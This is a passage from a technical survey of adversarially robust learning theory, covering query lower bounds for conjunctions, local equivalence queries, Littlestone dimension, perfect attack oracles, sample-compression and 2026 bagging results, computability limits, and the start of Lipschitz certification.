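Gourdeau and colleagues showed in 2022 that local queries do not raise the robustness threshold of conjunctions, even though they provide labels for points near the data, which are exactly the ones a robust learner lacks information about. Under the uniform distribution, with $\rho$ between 2 and $n/4$, a learner with $2^\rho$ examples and $2^{\rho-1}$ queries still fails, whatever the query radius.

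The proof makes the ground truth hard to identify by drawing it from many candidates. It uses two disjoint groups of $2\rho$ bits each. A conjunction $c_1$ requires a specific value for every bit in the first group, and $c_2$ does the same for the second. There are $2^{2\rho}$ ways to choose each conjunction, so there are $2^{4\rho}$ pairs. The proof picks a pair at random, and the ground truth is one of its two conjunctions.

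Any string matches exactly one possible $c_1$ and one possible $c_2$. A label of 0 therefore rules out at most $2^{2\rho+1}$ pairs, namely those that contain one of the two matching conjunctions. If all the labels are 0, the share of pairs that survive $2^\rho$ examples and $2^{\rho-1}$ queries is at least

$$1 - \frac{(2^\rho + 2^{\rho-1})\,2^{2\rho+1}}{2^{4\rho}} = 1 - \frac{3}{2^\rho} \ge \frac14.$$

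Both conjunctions in a surviving pair fit everything the learner has seen, so it can only guess between them. Each has a robust loss of at least 15/32 against the other, because an attacker can usually reach a string that satisfies only one of them. The learner's expected robust loss is therefore at least $\frac14 \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac{15}{32} = \frac{15}{256}$, or about 6%.

For larger $\rho$ the learner's expected robust loss is much higher than 6%. With $\rho = 40$, the theorem covers learners with about 1.1 trillion examples and 550 billion queries. All but about three in a trillion pairs survive, and an attacker can separate the two conjunctions in a pair from 79% of inputs, so this loss is close to 40%. The same counting supports a stronger bound than the published one. A quarter of the pairs survive any combination of up to $\frac38 \cdot 4^\rho$ examples and queries, which is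 about $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ for $\rho = 40$.

This argument does not depend on the query radius, because a query at any point tests only one candidate from each group. Decision lists and half-spaces include the conjunctions as special cases, so the bound also applies to both classes.

### Monotone conjunctions and the query radius

The counting argument relies on conjunctions that can contain both plain and negated bits. It does not apply to monotone conjunctions, because there is only one for a given set of bits. Gourdeau and colleagues left open whether monotone conjunctions also require exponentially many local queries. The question was still open in Gourdeau's thesis a year later, and no published answer seems to have appeared since.

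The answer depends on the radius. If the defender can query any point, $n$ queries identify a monotone conjunction exactly. The all-ones string always has label 1, and changing one of its bits to 0 changes the label if and only if the conjunction requires that bit. Since about half of random strings contain at least $n/2$ ones, a radius slightly larger than $n/2$ is enough to make these queries.

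When the radius is small, a simple argument (not from a published source) gives an exponential lower bound. Suppose the true classifier is one of two monotone conjunctions on random, separate sets of $2\rho$ bits. If a fraction $s$ of a string's bits are 1, the string satisfies a random conjunction with probability at most $s^{2\rho}$. Local queries start from random strings, in which about half the bits are 1, and can change too few bits to make $s$ large.

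For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = \lambda = 40$, suppose the learner has $2^{40}$ examples and $2^{40}$ queries. With probability above 99%, no example contains more than 627 ones, so no query contains more than 667. Each query then satisfies a given conjunction with probability at most $0.667^{80}$, which is less than 1 in 100 trillion. The chance that any of the $2^{40}$ queries satisfies either conjunction is below 2%. If none does, the learner sees only zero labels and has to guess, as before. In general, the learner needs on the order of $s^{-2\rho}$ queries, where $s$ bounds the fraction of ones in a query. This exceeds $2^\rho$ when $s$ is below about 0.7.

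### Asking whether a whole region is right

A learner asks for much more with a local equivalence query, which checks whether $h$ is right on the whole ball of radius $\lambda$ around a training input and returns a counterexample if it is not. Gourdeau and colleagues modelled these queries on the equivalence queries that Angluin defined in the 1980s, which compare $h$ and $c$ on all inputs.

If the query radius is smaller than the attacker's budget, even this oracle cannot give a guarantee for every distribution. Let the attacker flip three bits and let the oracle see two. Suppose the only input that ever occurs is the all-zero string, and the truth is one of

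$$c_1 = x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_2 = x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Every string within two flips of the all-zero string gets label 0 from both, so no number of queries can distinguish them. The attacker can set the first three bits to 1, and there $c_1$ returns 1 and $c_2$ returns 0. Whatever the learner predicts for that string is wrong for one of the two, and its expected robust loss is at least 1/2.

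The same construction works for any budget $\rho$ larger than $\lambda$, with conjunctions of $\rho$ and $\rho+1$ bits. It extends to every class with two functions that agree on some ball of radius $\lambda$ but not everywhere, since one can move the centre of the ball until a disagreement lies just outside the oracle's radius. It does not extend to parities, because two different parities disagree within one flip of any string, so an oracle of radius 1 can always distinguish them.

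### When the oracle sees as far as the attacker

When $\lambda = \rho$, a query reveals the robust loss of $h$ at one training input. The learner can then look for a hypothesis with robust loss 0 on every training input. The remaining question is whether that hypothesis also has low robust loss on new inputs.

For a finite class it does, by a standard argument. A hypothesis with robust loss above $\epsilon$ passes at one random input with probability at most $1-\epsilon$, and at $m$ independent inputs with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. Adding this up over all hypotheses in the class $\mathcal{H}$ shows that

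$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

training inputs are enough to exclude every bad one with probability $1-\delta$. The attacker's budget does not appear in the formula.

Gourdeau and colleagues bound the number of queries using the Littlestone dimension, a measure from online learning. It is defined by a game in which an opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then announces the correct one. The opponent may announce any label, as long as some function in the class fits all the labels so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner.

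Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves this number. For each input, it splits the functions that are still possible into those that label the input 0 and those that label it 1, and predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the full set, because an opponent could then force one mistake on this input and as many more as the full set allows, which is one too many. So each mistake, which rules out the group with the larger dimension, lowers the dimension by at least one.

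A learner can submit all these predictions together as a hypothesis. Each counterexample from the oracle is then a mistake in the game, so the oracle can return at most $d$ of them for a class of Littlestone dimension $d$. The hypothesis changes after each counterexample, and the learner may have to check all $m$ training inputs again, so the total number of checks is of order $m \cdot d$.

Conjunctions allow a much cheaper method:

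1. Start with a hypothesis that contains all $2n$ literals. It contradicts itself and always returns 0.
2. Query the oracle at each training input.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a counterexample, delete every literal that the counterexample violates, and query the same input again.

The learner never deletes a literal that belongs to the target conjunction, so its hypothesis can be wrong only by returning 0 where the correct label is 1. Each counterexample removes at least one literal. These deletions never introduce new errors, so an input that has passed once never needs another check. The learner therefore needs at most $m + 2n$ queries instead of roughly $m \cdot d$.

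There are $3^n$ conjunctions that don't contradict themselves, since each bit may have to be 1, have to be 0, or be free. For $n = 1{,}000$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $m = 11{,}016$, and the learner needs at most 13,016 queries. The general method could take about 11 million. (The first counterexample always removes exactly $n$ literals, so 12,017 queries are in fact enough.)

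These 13,000 or so queries are enough to protect against 40 flipped bits, or against 400, whereas membership queries would number in the trillions. The two counts are not comparable, because a single confirmation covers every string in the ball, and a ball of radius 40 around a 1,000-bit string contains more than $10^{71}$ strings. The theorem shows that such answers contain enough information for learning, but it does not show how anyone would produce them.

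### Half-spaces and attackers of limited precision

For half-spaces on bit strings, Gourdeau and colleagues use Winnow, an online algorithm by Littlestone that multiplies or divides the weights of the active bits after each mistake. If the weights are whole numbers whose absolute values, together with the threshold, sum to at most $W$, Winnow makes on the order of $W^2\log n$ mistakes. The learner needs on the order of

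$$m = \frac{n + \min(W, n)\,\log(n+W) + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples and $m \cdot W^2 \log n$ queries. This is a good bound when the boundary depends on a few bits with small weights. If $W$ is close to $n$, the number of queries grows roughly like $n^3$, up to logarithmic factors.

For half-spaces with real-valued inputs, the number of examples is still finite, of order $(n^3 + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon$ for $\ell_2$ perturbations, but the number of queries is unbounded. This happens even on a line, where a half-space is a threshold. If the learner's guess is slightly wrong, the oracle can return a point between the guess and the true threshold. It can keep doing this in ever smaller gaps because thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension.

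For a gap to solve this, it must separate the boundary from the perturbed inputs, not just from the training data. An earlier version of the paper said that a gap between the training data and the boundary was enough, and Gourdeau and colleagues corrected it with a small example. The inputs are $-1$ and $1$, the true threshold is 0 and the attacker's budget is 1.5. Both inputs are 1 away from the threshold, but both perturbation regions contain it, so the oracle can keep returning points ever closer to 0.

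Their alternative is to limit the attacker's precision. An attacker with precision $\tau$ can use a point $z$ only if the ball of radius $\tau$ around $z$ lies inside the perturbation region, and $h$ and $c$ are each constant on that ball and disagree there. This is a reasonable assumption for digital inputs, because each halving of the gap takes one more bit to write down.

For thresholds between 0 and $B$, the number of mistakes falls from infinity to $\lfloor \log_2(B/\tau) - 1 \rfloor$. For half-spaces, the learner can use the Perceptron, which corrects its weights by adding or subtracting each counterexample. If all perturbed inputs lie within distance $B$ of the origin, the Perceptron makes at most $B^2/\tau^2$ mistakes, so the learner needs on the order of $m \cdot B^2/\tau^2$ queries in total.

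Images of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1 lie within distance 28. The Perceptron could make 78,400 mistakes at $\tau = 0.1$ and 7.84 million at $\tau = 0.01$. On a line of the same length, the corresponding numbers are 7 and 10. Greater precision can therefore lead to many more mistakes for half-spaces, at least with this algorithm.

The resulting guarantee does not cover an attacker who can hit narrower targets, and for some classes it adds nothing beyond ordinary learning. A parity, for example, changes its label with every flip of a relevant bit, so it is not constant on any ball of radius 1, and an attacker whose precision is 1 bit or coarser has no permitted counterexample.

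### When one kind of query can replace the other

In ordinary learning, a learner with random examples does not need equivalence queries, because it can test a hypothesis on a fresh sample, which either contains a counterexample or shows that the error is small. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains, algorithms that learn a class exactly from membership and equivalence queries can therefore be adapted to use random examples and membership queries instead. The survey's examples include monotone formulas in disjunctive normal form (ORs of monotone conjunctions).

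In robust learning this substitution fails, because the only counterexample near an input may be a single string among a huge number. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* shows this with functions that return 1 on only one bit string, which are discrete analogues of the single-point classifiers that no query budget can certify. Suppose all the probability is on one input and the special string could be anywhere in that input's perturbation region. The region contains at least $(n/\rho)^\rho$ strings, which is more than any polynomial in $n$ if $\rho$ grows with $n$, so membership queries of any radius will probably miss the special string.

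At each training input, the learner submits the function that always returns 0 as an equivalence query of radius $\rho$. If the special string is within $\rho$ of any training input, the oracle returns it and the learner knows the target function. Otherwise, the oracle confirms that no training input is that close to the string. For 1,000 bits, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes about 7,000 queries.

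For parities, both kinds of query work equally well, and a radius of 1 is enough. A learner with membership queries takes one random example and flips each of its $n$ bits in turn. The label changes exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the parity. With equivalence queries, each counterexample gives a linear equation that does not follow from the earlier ones, so at most $n$ of them determine the parity. Labels of nearby points are informative when flipping a relevant bit reliably changes the label, as it does for parities but almost never does for long conjunctions.

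A local equivalence query can be more useful than a global one. Suppose the label equals one unknown bit, the only input is the all-zero string, and the attacker can flip one bit. The learner submits the function that always returns 0. An oracle of radius 1 has to return the string whose only 1 is at the unknown position, so one query is enough. A global oracle, which may choose from all strings, can return one in which half the candidate bits are 1, so the learner needs on the order of $\log n$ queries. Global queries can be better for functions that label a single string differently from all others. If the data consist of $1/\epsilon$ inputs whose regions don't overlap, one global query finds the special string, while a learner with local queries may have to search every region.

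### How many equivalence queries are unavoidable

The 2022 paper gave only upper bounds for equivalence queries and left lower bounds as an open problem. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* proves a lower bound using a restricted version of the Littlestone dimension. This version restricts the game described above by requiring the opponent to choose every input within distance $\rho$ of the first one. If the restricted dimension is $d$, then for some distribution every robust learner needs at least $(d-1)/2$ queries on average.

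In the proof, all the probability is on the first input, so the learner has to be right throughout that input's region. The opponent's strategy is a tree with an input at each branching point and one branch for each label. The correct labels follow a random path through the tree, and the oracle returns the first input on this path that the hypothesis misclassifies. The learner has even odds of having predicted the correct label at each branching point, so on average it needs a query for half of them.

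For conjunctions, the restricted dimension is at least $n$ once the attacker can flip two bits. With 1,000 bits, a learner therefore needs at least about 500 queries, compared with the 13,000 that the algorithm above may use. Most of the difference comes from the factor $1/\epsilon$ in the number of training inputs. For half-spaces with real-valued inputs, the restricted dimension is infinite, so no learner can succeed with a finite expected number of queries unless the attacker's precision is limited.

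Work on global equivalence queries suggests that an oracle that chooses counterexamples less maliciously helps some learners a great deal, but does not remove these bounds' dependence on the Littlestone dimension. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that, with randomly chosen counterexamples, the expected number of queries is at most proportional to this dimension. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to every oracle that would return the same counterexample if the hypothesis and the truth were swapped. It also proves that for each finite class some oracle of this type forces a number of queries of the same order.

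Their learner must always submit a function from the class. Suppose the class consists of functions that return 1 on exactly one of $n$ points. A hostile oracle can then force $n-1$ queries by always returning the learner's proposed point as the counterexample. A random counterexample reveals the right point half the time, so a constant number of queries is enough on average. If the learner could submit functions outside the class, it could submit the all-zero function and would need only one counterexample. The robust learners above can do this, so they have less to gain from random counterexamples.

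### What could answer an equivalence query in practice

Gourdeau and colleagues suggest adversarial training as an imperfect substitute. An attack program searches the region around each training input for a point that the current model gets wrong, and the developer adds that point to the training data with its correct label. The search can find counterexamples, but failing to find one doesn't confirm that the model is correct throughout the region.

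The sample-size argument still works if the attack misses some counterexamples. Suppose that, for every hypothesis, the attack succeeds on at least half of the inputs that have a counterexample. For a hypothesis with robust loss $\epsilon$, the attack then finds a counterexample at a random input with probability at least $\epsilon/2$, and doubling the sample restores the guarantee. In the example with conjunctions, that would mean about 22,000 training inputs. But the success rate has to hold for every hypothesis that training might produce, including those that training has shaped to resist this attack. Measuring that rate requires finding out which inputs are vulnerable, which is the same problem the certifier faces.

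Under exact-in-the-ball robustness, a model can also be wrong by keeping its label where the true label changes, as when a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8 and the model still returns 3. Most attacks miss these errors because they look for points where the model changes its label. The errors can't be detected from the model's outputs alone, so someone has to label altered images on which its prediction is stable. The results on membership queries show how many labels such a search can take.

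Braverman and colleagues instead consider counterexamples from the users of a deployed system. A company releases a model, waits until users flag an error, then updates the model and releases it again. Users often report that an answer is wrong without giving the right one. With two possible labels, the report still reveals the right answer, but with $k$ labels the expected number of rounds can grow to the order of $d \cdot k \log k$, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension. User reports include a human judgement of whether the answer is correct, which an attack program cannot provide. But they arrive only after the model has failed in use, and a period without complaints is little evidence of how the model handles inputs that nobody has tried.

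## What can a defender learn from an oracle that finds attacks?

A local equivalence query checks a hypothesis on a ball whose radius the learner knows. Montasser and colleagues' perfect attack oracle also works when the learner doesn't know the perturbation region. This is useful when nobody can write the region down, for example when it contains every image a person could not tell apart from the original.

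Each call to the oracle takes a predictor and a labelled example $(x, y)$, and either returns a point in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ that the predictor mislabels or confirms that there is none. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition of robustness used here, the correct label for every point in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is $y$, so the learner doesn't need an expert to label the counterexample. A defender who worries about both rotations and small pixel changes can build an oracle for each and call them in turn.

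Most of the results below assume that some classifier in the class has robust loss 0.

### Cycling through the sample

The simplest algorithm works like the general method for local equivalence queries. The learner goes through $m$ labelled examples repeatedly, calls the oracle on each, and gives every counterexample to an online learner that changes its predictor only after a mistake. The algorithm stops after a full pass without counterexamples. With the best online learner there are at most $L$ counterexamples, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension of the class, so the algorithm makes at most $L + 1$ passes and $m(L+1)$ calls.

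The final predictor has robust loss 0 on the sample, but it also has to work on new inputs. It depends only on the examples that produced counterexamples, and deleting any of the others would not change it. Divide the sample into $2L$ equal blocks. The examples that matter lie in at most $L$ of them, so at least half the sample had no influence on the predictor and serves as a test set. A predictor with robust loss above $\epsilon$ passes such a test with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon m/2}$, and there are fewer than $4^L$ ways to choose the blocks. The learner therefore succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

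$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(L \ln 4 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For example, with the 1,024 thresholds on a row of 1,024 points, a learner that always guesses the middle remaining threshold makes at most 10 mistakes, so $L = 10$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm needs 340 examples and at most 3,740 calls.

A defender with more data can save calls by using each example only once. The learner calls the oracle on fresh examples and stops when the oracle finds no attack on the current predictor for 54 examples in a row. The learner goes through at most 11 predictors, and the chance that it stops at one with robust loss above 10% is below 5%. This takes at most 594 examples and as many calls. In general, both numbers are of order $(L/\epsilon)\log(L/\delta)$.

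### Fewer examples, many more calls

The Littlestone dimension $L$ can be much larger than the VC dimension, which is 1 for thresholds however many points there are. Montasser and colleagues give another algorithm whose sample size depends on the VC dimension $d$ and the dual VC dimension $d^*$, but not on $L$. The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every combination of their labels occurs at some point. Half-planes have dual VC dimension 2, because two crossing lines divide the plane into four pieces, one for each combination of labels, while three lines make at most seven pieces and eight would be needed. In general, $d^*$ can be as large as $2^{d+1} - 1$.

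The algorithm has four stages:

1. Run the cycling algorithm on every small subset of the sample, with subsets of a size that depends only on $d$ and $d^*$. This gives a pool of predictors.
2. For each training example, collect one perturbation of every kind, where two points are of the same kind if every predictor in the pool gives them the same label.
3. Use boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to points that earlier predictors got wrong, to find predictors in the pool whose majority vote is right on all the collected points.
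4. Reduce the vote to a small random selection of these predictors, of a size that depends only on $d^*$.

In the second stage, the learner has to collect points from a region it doesn't know. It submits an artificial predictor that returns the correct label on the kinds of points already found and the wrong label on all others. The oracle then has to return a perturbation of a new kind or confirm that none are left. If a vote is correct on one point of each kind, it is correct on the whole region.

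With 100 examples and subsets of three, the first stage alone takes 161,700 runs. If each run produced a half-plane, the boundaries could divide the plane into about 13 billion pieces. The sample size is of order $d\,d^{*2}/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, but the number of calls is exponential in $d^2 d^{*2}$ and proportional to $L$.

If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a weighted-vote algorithm guarantees a robust loss of at most twice the lowest in the class, plus $\epsilon$. Montasser and colleagues get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss by trying every subset of the $m$ training examples to find the largest one that some classifier can fit robustly, which takes more than $2^m$ oracle calls.

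### How many calls are unavoidable

The lower bound comes from hiding a threshold in the perturbation regions. The points $x_1, \dots, x_k$ form a row, and the data consist of $x_1$ with label 1 and $x_k$ with label 0, each with probability 1/2. The region of $x_1$ contains all points up to some hidden position, and the region of $x_k$ contains the rest. The learner knows the data distribution exactly, so more examples can't help. It has to find the hidden position, because any predictor that is wrong at even one point of the row has robust loss at least 1/2.

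The oracle always returns the wrongly labelled point nearest to the submitted input, if there is one. Each call therefore has only two possible answers, so $T$ calls can distinguish at most $2^T$ positions. With $k = 1{,}024$ points there are 1,023 possible positions, and a learner that makes nine calls succeeds on only about half of them. This counting argument shows that at least $\log_2(k-1)$ calls are needed, twice the published bound.

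For thresholds, the number of calls must therefore grow in proportion to $L$. For other classes, the lower bound is logarithmic in the number of thresholds they contain. A class with Littlestone dimension $L$ is only guaranteed to contain about $\log_2 L$ thresholds, so the general lower bound is of order $\log\log L$. When $L$ is one million, the published bound shows only that about two calls are necessary, while the algorithms above may need millions.

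If $L$ is infinite, no fixed number of calls is enough for every region. A class is learnable with a perfect attack oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, whereas a learner that knows the region needs only a finite VC dimension. Half-spaces with real-valued inputs have finite VC dimension but infinite Littlestone dimension. Montasser and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that still learns them for a broad range of regions, with a number of calls that depends on how many bits are needed to represent the numbers.

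The paper's summary table doesn't quite match its theorems. It lists a call count of order $L$ from earlier work, while the theorem on cycling gives order $L^2$, though each is correct for its own algorithm. The table also lists a lower bound of order $L$ but omits that the proof covers only thresholds. For classes with no perfectly robust classifier, it lists a count that is exponential only in the two VC dimensions, but the theorem's count doubles with each additional training example.

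### Imperfect attackers and live attackers

Real attack programs miss some adversarial points. Montasser and colleagues show that the method with fresh examples still works with an imperfect attacker $\mathbb{A}$, even a randomized one, if the aim is to resist that same attacker. The learner can make

$$\Pr\left[\hat h\left(\mathbb{A}(\hat h, (x, y))\right) \ne y\right] \le \epsilon$$

with the same number of examples and calls as before. For the 1,024 thresholds, that is again at most 594 of each.

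How useful this guarantee is depends on the attack. If the attack always returns the original input, the defender is guaranteed only ordinary accuracy. A different attack, or the same one improved after training, may succeed far more often. The defender can at least repeat the method with each new attack to build a defence against it.

A defender who can keep updating a deployed classifier can limit how many attacks succeed, whoever the attacker is. Suppose that after every successful attack the defender sees the altered input and learns its correct label. Each success is then a mistake by the online learner, so at most $L$ attacks succeed. This holds for any perturbation region, even if the attacker knows the current classifier and changes methods at any time. With the 1,024 thresholds, at most ten attacks ever succeed. The bound doesn't limit when they happen, so the tenth could come years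 after the ninth. It also requires the defender to notice every success, which may be realistic for spam but less so for a forged document that passes inspection.

### Robust learning with an ordinary learner

In 2020 the same three researchers studied a defender who knows the region but has only a learning algorithm for the class with no built-in protection against perturbations. Montasser and colleagues recount that the defender can learn robustly by calling this algorithm as a black box, but that the number of calls must depend on the logarithm of the region's size.

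Boosting shows where the logarithm comes from. The defender replaces each training input with all its perturbations and boosts the ordinary learner until a majority vote classifies every perturbation correctly. A standard bound for $n$ points is $112 \ln n$ rounds. For 1,000 greyscale images with $17^{784}$ perturbations each, that is about 250,000 rounds, each with at least one call to the learner. This counts only calls, not running time, and a program that stored a weight for every perturbation would never finish.

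An example shows why a vote can't do with much less. Suppose each call returns a classifier that may be wrong on up to a third of the weight the defender has put on the points. An unhelpful learner can divide the region into three equal parts and make its errors on the part with the least weight. On each later call, it does the same within the part it last got wrong. After $T$ calls, every classifier is wrong on the same fraction $3^{-T}$ of the region, so no vote among them can correct it. For the images, this continues for more than 2,000 calls.

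With an attack oracle, the number of queries no longer depends on the region's size, because the oracle finds the remaining errors directly. However, the number does depend on the Littlestone dimension.

### When a few queries find every attack

The defender's problem becomes much easier if a few label queries are enough to find an adversarial point whenever one exists. Ashtiani and colleagues prove this in Theorem 28 for perfect, proper and efficient adversaries, which find such a point by querying at most $C$ points in the input's perturbation region.

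The proof uses sample compression. A compression scheme keeps a small part of a labelled sample and reconstructs from it a classifier that labels the whole sample correctly. The theorem requires the class to be properly compressible, which means that the scheme keeps on the order of $d \log n$ out of $n$ points and always reconstructs a member of the class.

1. Run the adversary on each of the $m$ training inputs and answer every query with that input's correct label. A perfectly robust classifier would give the same answers.
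2. Add the queried points to the sample with those labels, which gives at most $(C+1)m$ points.
3. Compress this larger sample. The reconstructed classifier is right on all the queried points, so the adversary would receive the same answers from it and find nothing. Since the adversary is perfect for every classifier in the class, the reconstructed classifier has robust loss 0 on the original sample.
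4. Replace each queried point that the scheme kept by the training input it came from and its position in the list of queries. Running the adversary again recovers the point.

The classifier now depends on a small number of training examples and a few extra bits, and the rest of the sample serves as a test set. The theorem gives a sample size of order $t \log^2 t$ with $t = d/\epsilon^2$.

For example, if the classifier is a half-plane and the adversary can move each input within a diamond-shaped region, the adversary needs only the four corners. The defender replaces each of the $m$ training inputs with its corners and finds the line that separates the two labels with the widest gap. At most three corners determine this line, and there are at most $(4m)^3$ ways to choose them. A line with robust loss above $\epsilon$ classifies all corners of the remaining examples correctly with probability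 at most $e^{-\epsilon(m-3)}$. Multiplying these two bounds shows that 240 examples are enough for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence. This figure is a new calculation based on an existing argument.

Ashtiani and colleagues also infer from the theorem that if robust learning takes many examples, adversarial points must be hard to find. They suggest that the apparent hardness of robust learning may therefore matter less against attackers with limited query budgets.

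However, the theorem covers only a narrow set of cases. A perfect, proper adversary with a fixed query limit exists only where exact certification is possible, and it is not possible for half-planes on a disc. Ashtiani and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper that a proper learner can still learn these half-planes robustly from a modest sample.

### What changed in 2026

When Theorem 28 appeared, the best general bound on the number of examples needed for robust learning was of order $d\,d^*$, which can be exponential in $d$. Two papers from 2026 reduce the bound to order $d$ for every class and every region, with no assumption about attackers.

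*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) uses bagging, a standard way to combine classifiers. The learner draws random samples with replacement from the training data, fits a classifier to each sample, and takes a majority vote. Each classifier is a robust risk minimizer, which means it has the lowest robust loss on its sample of any classifier in the class.

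A single robust minimizer can fail, and for some classes with VC dimension 1 every proper learner fails. An attacker can adapt the perturbation to one minimizer's particular errors, but to defeat the vote it must find a perturbation that fools at least half of the minimizers at once. The best such perturbation of each input depends only on how minimizers typically behave, so it can be treated as fixed in advance. The problem is then ordinary learning on altered inputs, and by ordinary learning theory most minimizers are right on most of those inputs.

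With $n$ examples, the robust loss of the vote is of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/n$, and the learner needs on the order of $d^* + \log(1/\delta)$ minimizers. Montasser also proves that for every $d$ there are classes with $d^* = 2^{d+1} - 1$ on which any learner that makes fewer than $d^*$ calls to a minimizer can fail, no matter how much data it has. For $d = 5$, 62 calls are too few, whereas ordinary learning needs only three calls to an ordinary minimizer.

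Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently reached the same sample size in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, with a short counting proof. Their learner fits a robust minimizer to every subset of the $m$ examples and takes a majority vote. Suppose that $q$ of the examples each have a perturbation on which the majority vote of the minimizers trained without that example is wrong, and fix one such perturbation for each.

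- A minimizer whose subset contains the example is right at the fixed perturbation. Of the others, at least half are wrong. So on average a minimizer is wrong at no fewer than $q/4$ of the $q$ perturbations, and at least a sixteenth of all subsets produce $q/5$ or more errors.
- When $q > d$, the class can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of errors on the $q$ perturbations. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^m / \left(16(eq/d)^d\right)$ subsets.
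- Every subset that produces this pattern leaves out all the examples on which it has an error, so there are at most $2^{m-q/5}$ such subsets.

The two counts are compatible only if $q \le 60d$. The average robust loss after training on $m - 1$ examples is therefore at most $60d/m$. For half-planes and a loss of 10%, this bound requires 1,800 examples. The compression argument for diamonds requires 240 and also gives 95% confidence. The constant in the general bound is probably far from the best possible.

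Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover classes without a perfectly robust classifier, where the sample size is of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$. All these rates match those for ordinary learning up to constant factors, so robustness requires at most a constant factor more examples in the worst case over data distributions. They improve on earlier bounds for learning with tolerance, which grow with the dimension of the space.

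These results make the reverse reading of Theorem 28 much less useful. Robust learning of a class with finite VC dimension never takes many more examples than ordinary learning, so a large sample size can't show that attacks are hard to find. The theorem is still interesting for proper learning, because its learner returns a member of the class, while the 2026 learners return votes. If a properly compressible class has no proper robust learner, then it has no perfect, proper and efficient adversary.

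The 2026 papers assume that the learner can compute a robust minimizer, which may be difficult, and leave open how to do so. The theorem's construction also solves this problem when $C$ queries per input find every attack and some classifier fits the sample robustly. An ordinary minimizer on $(C+1)m$ points is then a robust minimizer on the original $m$.

Bagging also helps a defender who has an attack oracle. The learner can run the cycling algorithm on each random sample instead of the robust minimizer. Montasser notes that this reduces the number of oracle calls from exponential to polynomial in $d$ and $d^*$, still multiplied by $L$.

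The table compares these methods, with orders of growth for a fixed confidence level and without logarithmic factors.

| Method | What one call does | Examples | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling through the sample | Attacks a predictor at one input | $L/\epsilon$ | $L^2/\epsilon$ |
| Fresh examples only | Attacks a predictor at one input | $L/\epsilon$ | $L/\epsilon$ |
| Pool of predictors, 2021 | Attacks a predictor at one input | $d\,d^{*2}/\epsilon$ | Exponential in $d^2 d^{*2}$, times $L$ |
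| Bagging, 2026 | Fits a classifier robustly to a sample | $d/\epsilon$ | $d^*$ |

### Can a perfect attack oracle exist?

For some regions, no computer program can act as a perfect attack oracle. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) studies inputs that are whole numbers, classifiers that are programs, and regions for which a program can decide whether $z$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}(x)$. A simplified version of one of its constructions shows why a perfect oracle can be impossible in this setting.

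Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and let the region of the even number $2i$ contain $2i$ and every odd number $2j+1$ such that program $i$, given its own number as input, halts within $j$ steps. Membership is easy to check by running the program for $j$ steps. The classifier that labels even numbers 0 and odd numbers 1 has an adversarial point at $2i$ exactly when program $i$ halts on that input, and no program can decide this for every $i$. The robust loss is therefore uncomputable, and so is a perfect attack oracle. An attacker who tries the odd numbers in order will still find an adversarial point if there is one, but no program can always confirm that there is none.

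Learning can be possible even when the robust loss is uncomputable. In another example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the inputs are divided into blocks, one for each logical formula, containing the formula and all its candidate proofs. The formula's region consists of the formula and its valid proofs. Every classifier in the class labels inputs 1 up to some cut and 0 afterwards. If the cut falls inside a block, computing the robust loss at the formula can require deciding whether a valid proof lies beyond the cut, which is undecidable in general. But a cut between two blocks never separates a formula from its proofs, and for every data distribution one of these cuts is at least as good as any other classifier in the class, so the learner can consider only these cuts.

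In other cases, computability does prevent learning. Gourdeau and colleagues construct a class and a decidable region for which a computable learner exists for ordinary loss and a finite sample is enough for robust learning. However, no computable learner can learn this class robustly when it may lack a perfectly robust classifier. They also give an example in which the robust loss is computable but no program can tell whether the class contains a classifier that fits a given sample robustly. The robust minimizers in the 2026 papers can therefore be uncomputable. But when the robust loss is computable and a program can list the class, trying the classifiers one by one eventually finds a perfectly robust fit if one exists.

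The impossibility examples rely on regions that a program cannot list completely. For digital images with a limited change to each pixel, a program can check every altered version, so a perfect oracle exists in principle, though each call could take up to $17^{784}$ evaluations in the earlier example. An oracle with access to the classifier's weights may need far less work. For a half-space and a disc, it only needs to check the input and the point of the disc that lies farthest towards the boundary. That shortcut does not extend to a majority vote of half-spaces, the kind of classifier that bagging produces.

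## How do known smoothness and added noise make certification possible?

The impossibility results for label queries rely on labels that can change undetected between two queried points. If a certifier can also read the classifier's scores and knows how fast those scores can change, it can rule out adversarial points in a whole ball with one query.

Take a classifier with two labels that calculates a score $f(z)$ and returns 1 when $f(z) \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The score is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

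$$|f(z) - f(z')| \le L\,\|z - z'\| \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

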